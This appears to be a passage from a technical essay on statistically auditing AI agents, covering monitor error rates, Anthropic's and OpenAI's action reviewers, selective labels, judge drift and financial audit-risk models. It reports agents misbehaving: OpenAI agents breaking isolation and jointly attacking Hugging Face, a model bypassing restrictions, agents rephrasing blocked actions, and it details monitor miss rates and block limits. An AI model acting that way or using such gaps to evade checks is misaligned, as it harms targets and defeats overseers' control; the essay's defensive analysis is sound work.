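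For allowed actions, however, the small sample leaves the break-even loss uncertain by a factor of three. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the $50 audit that averts 80% of a loss is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about $370,000, but the true threshold could be anywhere from $210,000 to $660,000. A sample with ten times as many harmful cases and the same share of misses would narrow the range for the miss rate to about 14% to 21%.

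At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, auto mode would block about 480 harmless actions for each harmful one. That may be tolerable when the agent only has to retry once after a false alarm. If every block led to a $50 audit, finding one harmful action would cost about $24,000, more than the $16,000 that the audit saves in the first section's example.

### Vague requests and planted commands

The ratio of 208 also depends on the kind of work the agent does. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that were vague about their targets. One was to cancel "stale" computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets, and a language model judged whether each action affected only those targets. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

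Across all tasks, auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%). It was about as likely to block a safe action as an unsafe one (a likelihood ratio of 0.96), so a block was not evidence of harm. The ratio varied by task and was about 4.5 for job cancellations. Most of the unsafe actions it missed came from a task in which the agent deleted stored files. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without checking.

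Ji and colleagues caution that their miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their results are still a good reason not to use Anthropic's ratio for an operator whose requests are often vague.

Miss rates also depend on what counts as harm. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote a source file. Auto mode allowed the command. That approval would be a miss if actions are labeled by the damage they cause, but could be correct if they are labeled by whether the user requested them.

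Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with people. During a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval request whose text had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the request, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The study gives no false-alarm rate for either, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it.

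The testers' results measure the fatigue that Turan had to assume. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even the early figure is below the 20% that Turan set as the minimum for an exhausted reviewer. If an audit stopped only 13.6% of harmful actions, the threshold for the $50 audit of a possible $20,000 loss would rise from 0.31% to 1.8%. However, the testers had no warnings from a monitor, and people may look harder at a request that a monitor has flagged.

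The testers were also poor at catching what auto mode missed. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked (15%) but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). If human and automated errors were independent, the expected number of refusals among those 116 would be about 16.

Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different users or tasks. In a separate test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The combined figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic beforehand, and Anthropic doesn't say how many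 attacks the test used.

### OpenAI's reviewer and its monitor of whole runs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. The reviewer, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, approves or denies each action before it runs. OpenAI instructs the main agent to respond to a denial by finding a safer path or asking the user, and repeated denials stop the run.

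In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

| Test | Result | Harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that users had approved | 99.1% approved | None identified |
| Overeager actions | 90.3% denied | Synthetic |
| Malicious instructions planted in content the agent reads | 99.3% denied | Synthetic |
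| MonitoringBench (hard version) | At least one action denied in 96.1% of runs | Test runs, not real traffic |

Trębacz and colleagues give no sample sizes for these rates and don't directly report a false-alarm rate. If every action that users approved was harmless, the false-alarm rate is 0.9% of reviewed actions, and a denial of an overeager action has a likelihood ratio of about 100. But people also approve dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, so some of the denials counted as false alarms may have been correct. The 99.3% for malicious instructions covers only certain kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions not serious enough to block.

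The 96.1% is a rate per run and the 0.9% is a rate per action, so dividing one by the other would give a misleading likelihood ratio of 107. If each run had 20 reviewed actions and errors were independent, about 17% of harmless runs would include a denial, and the likelihood ratio per run would be about 6.

The sandbox also affects the denominator of the denial rate, because the reviewer never sees actions inside it. Seven denials are about 1% of reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. Anyone who uses the smaller figure needs a miss rate that includes harmful actions inside the sandbox.

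OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another monitor, which the company built after a model designed to work for long periods behaved in unwanted ways during internal use. The monitor reviews the run so far for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. When it raises an alarm, it can in effect start an audit of the run by pausing the session and alerting the user, who decides whether to continue.

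OpenAI tested this monitor together with its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low in severity. It does not report a false-alarm rate, a miss rate or the number of cases. The model did not always misbehave in the same way during a replay, so even a count of alarms would need careful interpretation.

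### Fixed rules in place of a posterior

None of these published designs includes a base rate or a posterior that the system carries from one action to the next. Auto mode's language model and OpenAI's reviewer each give a verdict, not a probability. Anthropic doesn't describe a numerical threshold for auto mode. It makes the first stage more cautious than the second by changing the last instruction in the prompt. OpenAI doesn't explain how its monitor of whole runs uses the evidence to decide when to raise an alarm.

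Auto mode's limit of 20 blocks per session accumulates evidence crudely because it doesn't account for the number of actions checked. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 5,000 checked actions would have 20 blocks on average. The limit applies equally to that session and to one with 20 blocks in 100 actions.

A posterior would distinguish them by counting the allowed actions as well. Suppose the alternative to a harmless session is one in which 5% of checked actions are harmful. The monitor would then block

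0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.004 = 4.5%

of actions, compared with 0.4% in a harmless session. Each block would multiply the odds of a harmful session by about 11, and each allowed action would multiply them by 0.96, so about 57 allowed actions would cancel one block. The session with 5,000 actions would look harmless, and the one with 100 would not. This calculation assumes independent blocks, but an agent that retries the same action in slightly different words may collect three blocks for one piece of evidence, as with the repeated readings in Belief at Risk.

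### Agents that influence one another

A large test also establishes less when its results depend on one another. Anthropic does not say how many different commands its 1,053 testers saw. If they saw only 20, and auto mode always treated the same command the same way, its 937 blocks would be evidence of how it handles at most 20 commands.

Actions from the same request may not be independent, so Ji and colleagues resampled whole requests instead of single actions when they calculated their margin of error. The miss rate was 81.0%, with a range of 73.8% to 87.4%. This range was barely wider than if the actions had been independent, since each request produced only about two actions.

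Groups of agents can be far larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

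If each agent had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, the probability of at least ten attackers among 1,200 would have been below 1 in a million. The average rate could be the same if 1 group in 1,000 turned harmful all at once. An operator would then see no harm for a long time and then hundreds of alarms in a few days, far too many for a review team sized for the average rate.

The incident is closer to a single observation of a group than to 1,200 independent trials for estimating the rate. A Beta distribution with 700 harmful agents and 500 harmless ones would put the probability of joining between 56% and 61%, but in another group nearly all the agents might join, or none. Because agents that communicate can influence each other, an alarm about one agent should raise the prior probability of harm for every agent that can communicate with it, even before a monitor has flagged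 any of the others.

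## Getting labels from audits when outcomes come late and judges change

The base rates and error rates in the previous sections depend on labels, which are verdicts on whether past actions were harmful. An operator gets labels from audits and from outcomes that come to light later, such as a customer's complaint about a payment. Neither source covers every action, and a Bayesian model can allow for the gaps only if the operator has kept the right records.

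### The records a Bayesian monitor needs

| Record | What the operator uses it for |
|---|---|
| The action and its arguments | Grouping similar actions, so that large refunds and file edits can have different base rates |
| The state before and after | Establishing whether the action did harm and whether anyone can undo it |
| The agent's version and permissions | Keeping evidence about an old version apart from evidence about a new one |
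| The monitor's score and version | Checking how often actions with that score turn out to be harmful |
| The probability that the action would be chosen for audit | Working out how many similar actions each finding represents |
| The audit's finding, and who or what made it | Labelling the action, and withdrawing the label if the auditor proves unreliable |
| The outcome | Correcting findings that later events contradict |
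| The dates of the action, the audit and the outcome | Telling a harmless action from one whose harm nobody has reported yet |

The audit probability is the least obvious item to record. The operator has to store it when the action happens, because nobody could reconstruct it if the rule for choosing audits later changed.

### Misses that nobody looks for

If an operator audits only flagged actions, the audits cannot find actions that should have been flagged but weren't. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes it in child-welfare screening, where the outcome is known only for hotline reports that a person decided to pursue. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns records labelled by AI, says that checking only the flagged records is common practice. It recommends reading all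 the flagged records and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and the monitor flags 1,000. The operator audits every flagged action and finds that 9 were harmful. The operator also audits a random 1% of the 99,000 unflagged actions, which is 990, and finds 1 harmful action. Each finding counts for as many actions as it represents, which is 1 divided by its audit probability:

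estimated harmful actions = 9 × 1/1 + 1 × 1/0.01 = 109

The monitor therefore missed an estimated 100 harmful actions and caught 9. Without the random sample, the operator would have counted no misses. An operator who had the sample but not the audit probabilities might have pooled the audits, found 10 harmful actions in 1,990, and concluded that the agent had taken about 500.

The random sample doesn't change the probability that a flagged action is harmful, which is still 9 in 1,000. It changes the estimates for everything else:

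| Quantity | First section's example | Estimate with random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 920 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 90 | 8 |
| Probability that an unflagged action is harmful | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Loss above which an unflagged action is worth a $50 audit | $6.2 million | $62,000 |

These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a single finding. The 95% interval for the number of missed actions runs from about 3 to about 560, which corresponds to a miss rate between roughly a quarter and 98%. At the upper end, an unflagged action would have a 0.56% probability of being harmful. The operator would then need to audit everything, because that probability exceeds the 0.31% threshold for a possible $20,000 loss.

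With so little data, a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior gives a posterior mean of about 200 missed actions, while a prior centred on 1 in 10,000 and worth 10,000 observations gives about 18. The single finding is still strong evidence that this is not the monitor from the first section that missed only one harmful action. A 1% sample would have a 1% chance of including that action. If the monitor missed 100, the chance of finding exactly one is 37%, so the finding is 37 times as likely with 100 misses as with one.

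### What random audits cost

At $50 each, the 990 random audits cost $49,500, about as much as auditing all the flagged actions. If the auditor catches the one harmful action in time, that saves $16,000, so the operator pays a net $33,500 for better estimates. Auditing ten times as many unflagged actions would cost $495,000 and, if it found ten times as many harmful ones, would narrow the interval to about 48 to 184 misses.

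A model's predictions can make each audit more informative. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use an estimator that starts with a prediction for every case and corrects it with the audited ones. Applied to harm, it gives

estimated rate = average of [prediction + (audited/π) × (label − prediction)]

where "audited" is 1 or 0, π is the audit probability and the label is 1 for a harmful action. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that the audits are random and the operator knows their probabilities. Good predictions leave less to correct, so the result depends less on which actions happened to enter the sample.

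The alternative is to measure a monitor's error rates once and apply them everywhere, but those rates can change with the length of a run. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three automated judges, language models that grade an agent's work. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of web-browsing runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In a simulation with four agents, correcting a judge's scores with fixed error rates left biases of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

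In a harder simulation, auditing 12% of runs gave an average error of about 2 percentage points. That is small enough for comparing success rates, but it is 20 times a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

An operator can also audit some kinds of action more often than others. The most precise estimate comes from auditing each kind in proportion to √(m(1 − m)), where m is its probability of harm. A kind of action that is harmful 0.25% of the time would get five times the audit rate of one that is harmful 0.01% of the time. The operator has to estimate m from a random pilot. Setting a minimum audit probability prevents any one finding from counting for too many actions. The benefit was small in the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, where uniform auditing had only 7.7% more variance than the ideal allocation, but it could be larger where harm is concentrated in a few kinds of action.

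Operators also tend to check results as they arrive. In 200 simulated streams, an ordinary 95% interval, recalculated after every run, excluded the true rate at some point in 47% of streams. An interval based on an e-process did so in 0.5%. The e-process interval's coverage guarantee applies to one unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks, which is another reason to record the agent's version.

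Audit results can adjust the trigger itself. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose auditing every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-checking the others with a small fixed probability. Whenever an audit finds an error, the threshold changes by

η × (1 − π − α)/π

where η is a step size, π is the audit probability and α is the share of errors that may escape audit. Suppose α is 10% and the spot-check probability is 1%. An error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 89η, because it stands for about 100 errors that mostly went unseen. An error found where auditing was certain lowers the threshold by 0.1η.

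Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape audit differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where γ is the spot-check probability and n is the expected number of errors. The proof makes no assumptions about how errors arise, so the bound holds under drift, but it assumes that auditors are always right. With η and γ both at 0.01, the difference is at most 5 percentage points after 4,000 errors. At 109 harmful actions per 100,000, reaching 4,000 errors would take about 3.7 million actions. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare and offer a different measure for those cases. Their tests covered harmful requests to language models, text annotation and data labelling, but not agents' actions.

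A fixed filter without spot checks can save a lot of money but leave permanent gaps in the labels. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a filter that chose which actions a language model would audit cut the number of audits by about 71%. The share of unsafe runs detected fell from 81.5% to 72.8%, and the share of safe runs falsely flagged fell from 11.8% to 5.9%. Ten unsafe runs were detected only when the model audited every action. In five of them, the filter had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe, such as a software upgrade or a click in a browser. An operator who learned only from the filtered audits would never get labels for those actions.

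### Outcomes that arrive late

An auditor can't always tell whether an action was harmful. A payment may look legitimate until the account holder complains weeks later. Until then, the absence of a complaint is only weak evidence that the payment was harmless. If harmless payments never lead to complaints, the likelihood ratio for having no complaint, comparing harmful with harmless payments, is the share of harmful payments still unreported at the same age.

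Suppose people report 40% of harmful payments within a week and 90% within two months. A payment with a 0.9% probability of being harmful still has a 0.54% probability if no one reports it within a week, and 0.09% if no one reports it within two months. A trust score that counts every unreported payment as a success sets that probability to zero on the first day. It will therefore underestimate risk most for an agent's latest actions, which are also the best guide to a new version.

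Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, studies the same delay in card fraud. The paper gives each period a score between 0 and 1 for how well the available evidence supports decisions about a fraud model:

score = A × (0.20C + 0.30F + 0.30R + 0.20P)

C is the share of decisions with known outcomes. F measures how recent those outcomes are and halves about every 35 days. R is the model's accuracy at detecting fraud, and P is how closely current transactions resemble earlier ones. A is a penalty that applies when C or R is too low. An operator can calculate C and F from the dates in its records, but it needs the outcomes themselves to calculate R.

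To estimate R and P in the meantime, Solozobov lists seven kinds of substitute evidence:

- changes in the model's scores
- changes in the transactions
- the model's uncertainty
- disagreement between models
- signs such as complaints and manual reviews
- projections from early outcomes
- approximate labels from other sources

Solozobov tested only the first three, using 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, from a 182-day period. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and then altered the data in five later periods.

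| What changed | Periods in which the substitutes detected it | Final score from substitutes | Final score from true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not applicable | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Transactions | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Transactions and fraud labels | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Fraud labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The last row is zero because Solozobov relabelled fraudulent transactions as legitimate and changed nothing else, so there was nothing for the substitutes to detect. The perfect results are also less useful than they look. Solozobov counted a change as detected when the score fell more than 0.05 below the score for the same period without the change. A real operator has no unaltered copy of the period for comparison, and the score falls over time even without such a change.

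In a separate simulation without drift, the score took about 32 days to fall below 0.5, the level below which Solozobov considers the evidence insufficient. Solozobov tentatively suggests checking some true outcomes more often than every 30 days. But operators of AI agents couldn't adopt that figure as a schedule, because it depends on the assumed rate at which evidence ages and on a weak fraud model, which kept the score at about 0.66 even on the first day.

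The study contains no agents, but part of it applies to them. Substitutes can detect when an agent starts using new tools or handling larger payments, because its records will look different. They may miss an updated agent that makes the usual kinds of tool call for worse reasons. Card fraud mostly gets noticed because cardholders have a reason to check their statements, but people may never notice that an agent copied a confidential file. For such harms the outcome is missing rather than late, and random audits that examine the state before and after an action may be the only source of labels.

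### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

Many operators will use a language model as the judge, because human auditors are slow and expensive. If the judge's scores for an agent start to fall, either the agent has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* separates the two by having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Changes in the agent can't affect those items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

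The method uses two e-processes. One raises an alarm when the system's scores fall, and the other when the judge's scores on the fixed items move in either direction. If the alarm on the fixed items comes first, or within a set number of items after the other alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the system.

In the main tests, the judge re-scored one of 200 fixed items after every fifth new item. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 new items, and the judge changed after item 300. The table gives the share of runs in which the alarm on the fixed items detected the change, and the median delay.

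| Change in the judge | Assistants' replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Newer, more lenient model | 97%, after 498 items | 83%, after 555 items |
| Stricter scoring instructions | 97%, after 370 items | 100%, after 205 items |
| Artificial drop of 0.25 in scores | 97%, after 120 items | 100%, after 140 items |

The method's false-alarm rate, about 3%, was far below that of the rolling test described earlier. (The paper also gives 60 out of 60 for the lenient model on replies. The 97% probably excludes two runs in which the alarm came before the change.)

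Detecting a change is easier than telling whether the system or the judge changed. With only 50 fixed items and one re-scoring per 20 new items, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 artificial changes in the judge of assistants' replies to the system. With 200 fixed items, it still made this error in 29 of 120 runs with the stricter instructions. Allowing the alarm on the fixed items to occur up to 300 items later, instead of 50, reduced that to 10. The main setup also detected only 41 of 60 real declines in the system for replies and 56 of 60 for summaries.

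Humans label 200 items once. Running the judges costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every new item. A cheap judge that scores everything accounts for 12.5 percentage points of this, the expensive judge's sample of new items for 30, and the re-scoring for 20. A version that costs 21% of the same baseline misses most declines in the system.

None of the tests involved agents' actions, and rare harm would require a different set of fixed items. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, 200 randomly chosen actions will usually include no harmful ones, so the operator would have to add some deliberately. Small changes in the false-alarm rate would still be hard to detect. In the first section's example, an increase from 1% to 3% would lower the probability that a flagged action is harmful from 0.9% to 0.30%, just below the threshold for the $50 audit. With 100 harmless fixed items,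 that increase would raise the expected number of false alarms from one to three, but a monitor whose rate is still 1% has an 8% chance of producing three or more.

The human labels can become outdated too. If a company tightens its rules on customer data, a judge that applies the new rules will disagree with the old labels and appear to have drifted. The method also combines all topics, which makes a change in only one topic harder to detect. When both alarms go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, even if the agent has also got worse. In that case, an operator should re-audit recent actions with a judge whose error rates it knows before using the labels for those actions to update any probability.

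### Choosing cases as the audit goes on

Random audits find weaknesses slowly. An auditor who finds that an agent mishandled one foreign-currency refund will want to check more of them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what the auditor can conclude from cases chosen this way.

The audit tests two opposing hypotheses. The first is that the system has no failure mode, meaning no sizeable group of cases (at least 5% of the total in the experiments) on which its average performance is below a set standard. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find such a group within a given number of cases. Rejecting the first hypothesis shows that the system has a weakness, and rejecting the second means that it has passed this particular audit.

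Suppose the standard allows at most 1 harmful action in 1,000 in every sizeable group, and the auditor suspects a rate of 1 in 100 in some group. The auditor keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each harmful action multiplies it by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and each harmless one by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. As with E-valuator's ratio, if the system meets the standard, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whichever groups the auditor chooses. Two harmful actions within the first 179 audits would bring the product to at least 20, and the auditor could then reject the claim that the system meets the standard.

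Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on science questions with simulated weaknesses in chemistry, and on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The clinical system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% in individual categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and detected failures more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. On the science questions, an auditor given the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases.

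How reliable a pass is depends on the auditor. In the science test, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness, because they rarely looked in the right place. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has checked the agreed number of cases, since the auditor might still find a weakness. A system can also pass while doing serious harm in a group too small to count. If 1 action in 10,000 is a transfer to a new overseas account and all these transfers are harmful, they could be hidden among thousands of harmless payments in any group that makes up 5% of actions.

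An operator can't estimate the overall rate of harm from cases an auditor chose on a hunch, because nobody knows how likely each case was to be chosen. If an auditor examines 50 suspicious refunds and finds 10 harmful ones, the rate among all refunds could be far from 20%. The operator can still use those findings by setting the 50 refunds aside, estimating the number of harmful refunds among the rest from a random sample, and adding the 10 already found. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine, but recommends choosing some cases at random, either overall or within each part of the organisation, to measure trends.

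An adaptive audit can still estimate an average if a known rule determines what gets audited. The estimator used by Ameur and colleagues allows audit probabilities to depend on earlier findings, as long as the operator sets and records each probability before learning the label. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) instead presents a method for choosing extra test runs to cover situations the agent often meets but its logs seldom contain. The method greatly reduced error in estimates of average performance in a simple grid world, and also helped in a simulated moon landing and in driving. It doesn't yet estimate the worst outcomes, which matter most to an operator worried about rare, severe harm.

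## What a clean audit record can support

An operator who wants to give assurance about an agent may have little evidence except a long record of audits that found nothing wrong. Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for decades, because they check a sample of a company's transactions and then give an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

### The audit risk model

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards for public companies in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter. This depends on how likely such a misstatement is and on detection risk, the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, multiplies the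 risks together:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The appendix splits each factor in two and warns that the formula isn't complete. Auditors can use the formula to plan their work. If the risk of misstatement is 50% and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, the tests can miss no more than 10% of misstatements.

Suppose the auditor carries out those tests and finds nothing. The probability that the accounts contain a misstatement is now 9.1%, not 5%. Of 100 such companies, 50 have misstated accounts, and the tests miss 5 of them. The other 50 have sound accounts and pass. That makes 55 clean audits, of which 5 are wrong, and 5/55 is 9.1%. With R for the risk of misstatement and D for detection risk,

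probability of misstatement after a clean audit = RD / (RD + 1 − R)

The product RD is the probability, before the audit, that the accounts are wrong and the auditor will miss it. The posterior is this product divided by the probability of a clean audit, which is at most 1, so the posterior can't be lower than the product. *Audit risk in terms of probabilities* (1994) argues that the posterior is the more suitable measure of audit risk.

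Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, calculated how much the two can differ. The figures below assume three checks that miss 30%, 40% and 25% of misstatements, so 3% of misstatements get past all three.

| Prior probability of misstatement | Product | Probability if no check finds anything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
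| 75% | 2.25% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 21% |
| 100% | 3% | 100% |

In the last row, the auditor already knows that the accounts are wrong, so a clean result can only mean that the checks failed. With a prior of 75% and a target of 3%, the posterior formula requires a sample about 2.2 times as large as the product formula does. A Canadian professional study had already adopted the posterior formula, and *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) contrasts that formula with the multiplication used in the United States and Britain.

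Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, agreed that the product can understate the risk. But Kinney thought an auditor who expected misstatements would probably estimate their size or have the client correct them, instead of relying on the formula. Kinney also pointed out that Leslie's version ignores false alarms. If sound accounts sometimes fail an audit, passing is weaker evidence that they are sound. In the 25% row, adding false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% to two of the checks raises the probability of misstatement from 0.99% to 1.16%.

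For a single action by an agent, the product and the posterior are almost equal because the prior probability of harm is low. The difference matters more for claims about the agent itself. Suppose an operator thinks a new agent is equally likely to cause harm once in 10,000 actions, which is acceptable, or once in 1,000, which is not. The operator audits 2,300 random actions and finds no harm. The probability of that record is 10% at the higher rate and 79% at the lower rate. For the higher rate, the product is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%, but the posterior probability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.79), or 11%.

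### How many clean audits a claim needs

An operator usually has to consider every possible rate of harm, not just two. Starting from the flat prior used in Beta counting, the probability that the rate exceeds r after n clean audits is

(1 − r)^(n + 1)

The chance that n audits are all clean falls to 5% when the error rate r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Sixty clean audits therefore support the claim that the rate is below 5%, which matches an example in *AS 2315*. Kinney explains that the example was meant to show auditors that a sample of 5 or 10 is too small even if it contains no errors.

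A sample of 60 is also far too small for an agent. Supporting a claim that fewer than 1 action in 10,000 is harmful takes about 30,000 clean audits, which would cost $1.5 million at $50 each. If the operator finds one harmful action, the number of audits required rises to about 47,000.

Those figures assume that an audit always recognises harm. If it catches 80% of harmful actions, the operator needs 30,000/0.8 = 37,500 clean audits. If it catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the operator needs about 220,000. The PCAOB likewise notes that an auditor can examine every transaction in a set of accounts and still miss a misstatement. More audits don't make up for an unknown catch rate, but an operator can estimate the rate by planting known harmful actions among the cases under audit.

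### Which actions the record covers

The calculation also assumes that the audited actions are a fair sample of those the claim covers. The PCAOB says every item should have a chance of being selected, and the sample should ideally be drawn from the whole period under audit. Random audits can meet this condition, but auditing only flagged actions can't, because unflagged actions are never selected.

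Even a random sample of an agent's log can't include an action that the log omits. *AS 2315* describes the same problem in accounting, where a sample of recorded debts cannot reveal unrecorded ones. The auditor can instead look at later payments, some of which will be for purchases missing from the books. Similarly, an operator could sample payments from the bank's list and check that each appears in the agent's log.

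A sample that is large enough for the overall rate may contain few examples of a dangerous kind of action. Suppose overseas transfers make up 1% of an agent's actions. A random sample of 30,000 actions would include about 300 transfers. If all 300 are clean, the operator can conclude only that at most about 1% of transfers are harmful. If nothing else the agent does is harmful, the overall rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. But if transfers later grow to 10% of the agent's work, the overall rate could be 1 in 1,000 even if the agent has not changed. Financial auditors handle a related problem by examining every item large enough to cause a material misstatement by itself. An operator could likewise audit every large transfer and sample the rest.

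A clean record is also weaker evidence when actions are dependent. If harm tends to affect whole runs, 30,000 audits spread over 600 runs are closer to 600 independent observations. A clean record would then support only the claim that less than about 0.5% of runs are harmful.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before any audit, the flat prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. An operator who has tested the agent in a sandbox and put hard limits on its permissions may have reason to be more confident, but would struggle to justify a probability for every possible rate.

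Researchers including Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for safety-critical software such as nuclear protection systems. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior. CBI then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs on the data and takes the lowest resulting confidence in the claim.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to self-driving cars. The example claim is that a car causes fewer than 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, the figure for human drivers in the United States in 2013. The developer aims for a rate 100 times lower. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal and has no opinion about how the remaining 10% of probability is spread over higher rates.

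If testing produces no fatalities, the worst prior makes that clean record as uninformative as the stated beliefs allow by putting all its probability on two rates. It puts 90% on the goal itself, because that rate is the least likely to produce a clean record among those that meet the goal. It puts the other 10% just above the claimed limit, where an unacceptable rate is most likely to produce a clean record.

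The rest is Bayes' rule in odds form. The prior odds are 9 to 1 and a confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record must supply a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or 2.11. With p for the claimed limit and ε for the goal, n clean miles supply a ratio of about e^(n(p − ε)). The distance needed is therefore

n = ln(2.11)/(p − ε) = 0.747/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)

or about 69 million miles. With a prior confidence of only 10%, it would be 476 million. A well-known study by the RAND Corporation used a classical method with no prior, which gives 275 million, and a flat prior gives the same answer to within one mile.

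The same formula gives the number of clean audits an agent would need for 95% confidence that fewer than 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, if audits catch all harm:

| Goal | Prior confidence that the agent meets it | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 8,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 32,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 57,100 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 14,900 |
| 1 in 11,000 | 90% | 82,200 |
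| None (flat prior) | Not applicable | 30,000 |

CBI can require more audits than a flat prior, even though the flat prior looks more pessimistic. A flat prior spreads most of the doubt over high rates, such as 20% or 50%, which a few dozen clean audits rule out, whereas CBI puts all the doubt just above the limit, where it is hardest to remove. The last CBI row requires many audits because the goal is so close to the claim that the audit record would look nearly the same at either rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that no number of clean audits can support a claim stricter than the goal.

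The reduction in the first row comes entirely from the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulations, or from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. For an agent, a payment cap enforced outside the language model might be one such subsystem. It would support a belief about the size of losses, but not about how often the agent emails the wrong person.

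### When the worst case isn't bad enough

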